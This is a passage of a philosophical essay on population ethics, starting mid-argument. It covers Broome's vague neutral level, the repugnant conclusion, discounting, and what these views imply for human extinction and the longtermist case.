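2. The world with Cain at 10 is definitely better than the world with Cain at 5.
3. By transitivity, the world without Cain is definitely not better than the world with Cain at 10.
4. But it is indeterminate whether the world with Cain at 10 is better than the world without him, because 10 is at the edge of the range.

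The last two steps imply that adding Cain at 10 may be better than not adding him, and is definitely not worse. Broome accepts what he calls the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. It follows that adding Cain at 10 is definitely better, which contradicts step 4. Since the edge of the range is surely vague, Broome concludes that no level can be definitely inside it.

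Erik Carlson published a counterexample in 2004. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one has rhetorical skills that the other lacks. Suppose it is indeterminate whether these skills make someone a better philosopher, but they definitely don't make anyone a worse one. Then the philosopher without them is definitely not the better of the two, but it is indeterminate whether the other is. According to Rabinowicz, adding a person near the edge of the neutral range is very similar, because her existence definitely doesn't make the world worse but may or may not make it better. Broome received Carlson's paper just as *Weighing Lives* went to press and added a footnote acknowledging its force.

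In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2021), Broome concedes that the collapsing principle is not always true. He was convinced by an example from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and has no other preference about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. France is definitely no worse than Ireland, and it may be better, so the principle implies that it is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about China and France implies that France is definitely not large. Both conclusions contradict France's being a borderline case. Broome thinks the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

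Broome now relies more on other arguments. One is that incommensurateness should come in degrees. If 4 and 8 are both definitely in the neutral range, adding a person at 8 compares with adding nobody in the same way as adding a person at 4 does, even though the life at 8 is better. Vagueness allows for a difference, because if ν could be anywhere from 0 to 10, a life at 8 is above more of its possible positions than a life at 4. Broome considers this argument inconclusive.

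His main argument again uses the example of Sartre's student. On Monday the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he takes a dangerous one instead of staying. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If staying is definitely incommensurate with both journeys, each choice was permissible and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the comparison is only vague, then however we make it precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. He must then have made at least one wrong choice, though there may be no answer to which it was.

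The same reasoning applies to population. Suppose a planner rejects a policy that would add a person at 8 and later adopts one that adds a person at 4. Rejecting the first policy was worse than adopting it if ν is below 8, and adopting the second was worse than rejecting it if ν is above 4. Since ν must be below 8 or above 4, at least one of the planner's choices made the world worse than it could have been.

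Rabinowicz can also say that the student went wrong. The student's choices suggest that he prefers staying to the safe journey, the safe journey to the dangerous one, and the dangerous one to staying. Rabinowicz holds that such circular preferences are never permissible. Broome replies that the usual argument against circular preferences is that they lead to outcomes like the student's, so that argument can't also explain what is wrong with his outcome. The student might also have changed his mind between Monday and Tuesday.

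That last reply creates a difficulty for Broome's view. If people may change their minds about hard choices, it isn't obvious that the student did anything wrong, and Broome himself once held that the student hadn't. The case against a neutral range is therefore weaker than it was in the book, where Broome argued that a definitely neutral level was impossible. He now argues that vagueness better explains choices like the student's.

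The choice between the two accounts matters little in practice. Broome says in the book that knowing what to do is just as hard when it is indeterminate which option is better as when the options are incommensurate. In *Publications to 5 July 2023*, he describes a later paper in which he allows that many lives can't be ranked precisely even against each other. He builds this imprecision into a utilitarian theory with a neutral range and concludes that it makes "not much" difference to population ethics.

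### Is the repugnant conclusion still a refutation?

For decades, many philosophers held that any adequate theory of population must avoid the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Broome, rejected that requirement in a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agree that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other features of a theory may prove decisive. They don't say that the conclusion is true, and they take no position on whether avoiding it is desirable.

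The signatories have different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about large numbers, as Broome does, or suspect that we imagine ourselves among the people in each population and so favour the smaller, happier one. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to test anything, and cite *Weighing Lives* in support.

They also argue that theories which seem to avoid the repugnant conclusion imply something like it when people are added to an existing population. Take the average view, and suppose a thousand people have already lived at −50. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −48.5, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the 100,000 people with poor lives. If this is repugnant, rejecting Broome's theory in favour of the average view doesn't help.

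The statement also cites a late change of mind by Parfit, who came to think that it was a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions are implausible. Zuber and colleagues add that he still might not have agreed with them.

Other philosophers are still trying to avoid the conclusion. Parfit reached it through a series of populations, each larger than the last, slightly less well off, and apparently better. If every step is an improvement, transitivity makes the last population better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because some of the steps are only "almost better", and that relation is not transitive. On Broome's formula, the improvements end once the lives have fallen to ν, because adding more lives at that level doesn't make the world better. If ν is vague, so is the point at which the improvements end.

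## What follows for human extinction and the longtermist case?

Extinction is the largest possible fall in population, so theories of population disagree sharply about it. Twelve years before *Weighing Lives*, Broome (1992), in *Counting the cost of global warming*, asked what total and average utilitarianism imply if global warming causes human extinction. On the total view, extinction would remove all the wellbeing of everyone who would otherwise have lived, so even a slight chance of it might be the most important thing about global warming. On at least some versions of the average view, extinction might not be very bad, because it might hardly change the average wellbeing of the people who do live.

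*Weighing Lives* rejects both the average view and the intuition of neutrality, but Broome did not conclude that extinction would be a disaster. In a passage from *Climate Matters* (2012), quoted in a note to Frick's *On the survival of humanity*, he says we must expect the absence of future people to be either good or bad. He finds it more plausible that it is bad, but thinks we have "a lot of work to do" before we can be sure. In *A small chance of disaster* (2013), he estimated that extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing, a figure he called very conservative. If those absences are bad, he wrote, they might dominate our calculations of expected utility.

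In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, a handbook chapter published in 2022, Broome compares strong action on the climate to the lifeboats on a ship. Few ships sink, but all should carry lifeboats because sinking without them would be so dreadful. Extinction through climate change is also very unlikely, though scientists can't rule out warming of ten degrees or more. But we insure only against bad events, so the comparison works only if extinction would be bad. Many people who are drawn to the intuition of neutrality also think that extinction would be very bad, and Broome takes this conflict as a reason to question both intuitions.

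### How much is at stake, and in which direction?

Suppose ten trillion more people will live if humanity survives, with an average lifetime wellbeing of 6. By Broome's formula, their existence is worth ten trillion times (6 − ν).

| ν | Value of the ten trillion lives | Value of cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +60 trillion | +60 million |
| 5 | +10 trillion | +10 million |
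| 7 | −10 trillion | −10 million |

Extinction would also harm the people alive at the time. If eight billion people each lost 4 units of wellbeing, the total loss would be 32 billion units, whatever ν is. Cutting the risk by one in a million would be worth 32,000 units to them. Even when ν is 5, the value of the future people is about 300 times as large, and when ν is 7 it is equally large but counts against survival.

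If we give up neutrality, the stakes of extinction are therefore enormous, but whether it would be good or bad depends on how well future people will live and on where the neutral level lies. If ν is vague between 5 and 7, it is indeterminate whether these ten trillion lives would make the world better. Broome wanted ν well above zero to soften the repugnant conclusion, but the higher ν is, the better future lives must be for their absence to be a loss.

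### Can we count the future for less?

The only other way Broome sees to stop distant population changes from dominating our judgements of goodness is to discount later wellbeing by a constant percentage each year. He calls this opportunistic, because the difficulty comes from changes in population and not from the passage of time. If the population changed very quickly, discounting wouldn't help.

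Discounting also has implications for the past that are hard to believe. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Caesar's Gallic Wars would count for as much as roughly 400 million deaths in the Second World War. Any rate high enough to make distant population changes unimportant would make Caesar's killing of thousands far worse than the killing of millions in the World Wars.

Most people who favour discounting would apply it only to the future, but then the value of an event depends on when we assess it. Suppose we can save one person today or a hundred people in 500 years. At 1% a year, the hundred count for about 0.7 of a person now, so we should save the one. In 500 years, people who don't discount the past will judge that we should have saved the hundred. We can know this in advance, but if we discount, we should still save the one. Broome finds this very implausible. He objects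 only to discounting wellbeing itself, so economists can still discount future income on the ground that richer people gain less from it.

Broome tentatively suggests that governments may have no moral responsibility towards population, which would do more to weaken the longtermist case. If a government were entitled to ignore the ten trillion future people, it would have only an ordinary reason to prevent a catastrophe, worth 32,000 in the example rather than millions. It would still have any duty not to kill existing people.

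### How longtermists reach a verdict

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists think preventing extinction is among the best ways to do this. They use Broome's argument to answer the objection that nothing is lost when people never come to exist, and add their own premises to show that the loss is very bad.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves set out these steps in a talk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, she contrasts a "dismissive view", on which only the pain and suffering of extinction are bad, with a "serious view", on which the loss of future lives is also bad and vastly more important (Greaves 2016). She suggests that this loss could amount to about a million years of human life at its present level, which would make it 100,000 times as important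 as improving all lives by 10% for a century.

Greaves cites *Weighing Lives* for the claim that the intuition of neutrality is natural but incoherent. She then rejects three attempts to build a theory on it. In the first, adding a person always leaves the world equally good, which leads to the contradiction Broome described. The second makes any two populations of different sizes incomparable, but a million extremely happy people are clearly better than a million and one extremely miserable people. The third counts only people alive now, which implies that future bliss is no better than future hell.

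She also rejects the average view, partly because it implies the sadistic conclusion, which leaves the total view as the leading candidate. But her survey doesn't include Broome's own view, which sets a positive neutral level. She would presumably reject that view too because it implies the sadistic conclusion, but Broome is willing to accept a version of that conclusion. Her argument about incomparability also doesn't apply to the limited neutral range that Rabinowicz defends, since extremely miserable lives lie outside it.

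William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, comes closer to Broome's formula in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Plant (2023) explains in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that MacAskill argues for the total view but adopts a "low but positive critical level" because he is uncertain about moral theories. Someone who thought ν equally likely to be 0 or 4, for instance, could calculate expected value as if it were 2, which would make the ten trillion lives worth 40 trillion. Broome can't average like this if ν is vague, because then there is no correct level to be uncertain about. MacAskill also argues, speculatively, that future lives will generally be good. He needs both premises, since a low ν would not make extinction bad if most future lives were miserable.

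Toby Ord, also at Oxford, tries to make the case for preventing extinction depend less on population ethics. In Appendix B of *The Precipice* (2020), he finds counterintuitive implications in views on which only people who will exist anyway matter. He concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even if we take seriously the theories on which the loss of future people doesn't matter. Uncertainty about theories supports this conclusion, because if the loss is terrible on one theory and doesn't matter on another, only the first gives us a reason to act. But this reasoning doesn't work against a theory with a high neutral level. If ν is 7 and future lives average 6, the theory gives us a strong reason not to prevent extinction.

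### Is the longtermist case one-sided?

Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, complains that MacAskill calls his premises simple and uncontroversial when they aren't. Plant says the obvious-sounding premise that future people count is really the premise that hypothetical people count, because the existence of almost everyone in the far future depends on what we do. Many philosophers reject that premise. Plant also finds MacAskill's dismissal of neutrality too quick, and MacAskill's defence of the total view takes only about four pages.

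Plant also doubts that we can make future people's lives go better. If a policy leads to Bob's birth instead of Angela's, it makes neither of their lives better. A longtermist can reply that the world may still be better. If Angela's lifetime wellbeing would have been 5 and Bob's is 8, the world is better by 3 under Broome's formula, whatever the value of ν, because both outcomes contain the same number of people.

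This reply also limits how much neutrality weakens the case for longtermism. MacAskill writes that someone who accepts neutrality might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. She would still want to protect civilisation, both to prevent deaths and to preserve future art and science. Plant is right that MacAskill's book gives the opposing arguments little space, but accepting them would weaken the case for preventing extinction more than the case for improving the future.

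A positive ν has a similar effect. Raising the average wellbeing of ten trillion people from 6 to 6.6 is worth 6 trillion whatever ν is. That is a tenth of the value of their existence if ν is 0, but more than half if ν is 5. Our priorities should also depend on what we can change. Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, notes in online forum comments that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values and institutions may wash out unless something locks them in. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) suggests that preventing extinction is more tractable because more people want it, but that work on values is more neglected.

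On neutrality itself, Mogensen sides with Broome. He offers an argument that he thinks he owes to the philosopher Teru Thomas, which compares four worlds:

- A = (5, −2, –, –)
- B = (5, –, 2, 2)
- C = (5, 2, 2, –)
- D = (5, −2, 7, –)

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so suppose they are equally good. D is better than C, because the same people exist and their total wellbeing is higher, so D is also better than B. If B were better than A, D would have to be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, which is supposed to be neutral. It follows that B isn't better than A, although B replaces a miserable life with two good ones. (Mogensen gives the third person in D a score of 6, but that only makes the total equal to C's, so the example needs at least a little more.)

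A defender of neutrality could refuse to call D better than C, since one person has a decent life in C but a miserable one in D. But the third person's gain could be much larger if the neutral range has no upper limit. Mogensen concludes that neutrality is very hard to defend as a claim about which outcomes are better. Like Broome, he finds it more plausible as a claim about our obligations.

### What greedy neutrality does to extinction

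Some philosophers have argued that neutrality makes extinction desirable. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable, which is bad, and the happy ones will count for nothing. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this doesn't follow. The example starts with one person at wellbeing level 5. Adding two people at level 1 does not make things worse. Lowering one newcomer to −1 and raising the other to 5 then seems an improvement. The final world is therefore not worse than the first, even though it contains a new life that is not worth living, so the happy life has cancelled the badness of the miserable one.

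But greedy neutrality can also cancel the reasons for wanting humanity to survive. Suppose the neutral range runs from 5 to 7 and ten trillion future people would live at 6. As in the global warming example, their existence then contributes anything from plus ten trillion to minus ten trillion. That range is far larger than the 32 billion lost by the people the catastrophe kills, so extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves can't defend that view with a neutral range.

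Frick faces a form of this difficulty. He rejects what he calls the argument from additional lives, according to which we should ensure humanity's survival because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The right response to some valuable things is to protect them, not to make more of them. Frick compares humanity to a language or a species, which can last a long time if people look after it, and contrasts these with a concert, which we value without wanting it to go on. On this account, extinction could be a great loss even if it didn't matter that trillions of happy people would never live.

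This explains why someone who is neutral about having children might still be horrified by extinction. It doesn't support the longtermist calculation, because a small population that lasted would preserve humanity as well as a vast one. Frick also leaves open how strong the reasons for survival are. Mogensen points out that a greedy neutral range could cancel humanity's final value just as it cancels other goods. Frick accepts that neutrality is greedy, so he can't easily show that survival would be better overall. But he set out to answer whether we have a moral reason to protect humanity, and he can still say that we do.

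### Animals and the neutral level

Broome's theory leaves out the wellbeing of animals, but Mogensen thinks animals could change the verdict on human extinction. Populations of terrestrial vertebrate species have declined by an average of 28% over about forty years, largely because of human activity. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, the total view could favour a world with many more of them and no humans, which would make the repugnant conclusion a practical question.

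A positive neutral level reverses the problem. If ν is 5 for every creature, an animal whose life scores 0.1 makes the world worse by 4.9, while a person at 6 improves it by only 1. The destruction of wildlife would then count strongly in humanity's favour. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson avoid this by setting a lower level for species whose lives are less unified over time. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans, which is another repugnant conclusion.

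Mogensen raises a similar question about a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of human minds and make copies that last only minutes or hours. Even if every copy is happy, a life that short would probably fall below a positive ν. This future might be very good on the total view, but it could be a catastrophe if ν is positive.

Mogensen's paper also complicates Broome's early contrast between total and average utilitarianism. When many lives are already fixed, the average view works much like Broome's formula with ν set at the average wellbeing of those lives. If that average is 4, adding people at 6 is good. If wild animals belong in the average and mostly live badly, adding even people whose lives are not worth living could raise it. Extinction can therefore matter on the average view too.

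### Does the population recover after a catastrophe?

Longtermists often give extinction special priority because it is permanent. Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between them is greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years. Alexandrie and Eden ("Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?", in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025) object that this argument works only if the population recovers.

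They imagine governments that care only about people alive now and divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same expected number of those people whichever risk it reduces. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people kills a tenth as many as extinction would, so the extra dollar must reduce its probability by ten times as much. If the catastrophe also permanently lowers the future population by 10%, the dollar does equal long-run good whichever risk it reduces. If the population recovers, so that only 1% of future lives are lost, the dollar does ten times as much good when spent on preventing extinction.

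Whether it recovers depends on how people decide to have children. In their earlier working paper, Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare three models:

- **Malthusian model.** Natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, the survivors have more resources each and have more children, until the population returns to its limit.
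- **Social model.** Families aim for a size set by social norms. A catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it permanently half as large as it would have been.
- **Barro-Becker model.** Parents respond to wealth and wages. When workers are scarce, wages rise, which makes children more affordable but also makes it more costly to take time off work to raise them. The population may never recover, and the loss can even grow.

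A war that destroyed half the population and half of all factories and other capital could have permanent effects even without the social model. Wages and wealth per person would stay the same, so the survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families.

Broome believes that population changes persist, which aligns him with Alexandrie and Eden. If he is right, smaller catastrophes also reduce the population lastingly, and extinction is only the most extreme case. If the population instead recovers from smaller catastrophes, extinction is especially important, but the descendants of people saved by safer roads add little to the total number of people who ever live. A longtermist can't consistently assume that the population recovers when arguing that preventing extinction takes priority, and that changes persist when counting the benefits of saving lives today.

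The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right. Economists generally regard the Malthusian model as a poor description of modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. But Broome's estimate of tens of trillions of people covers thousands of years, long enough that limits on land or energy could again determine how many people can live.
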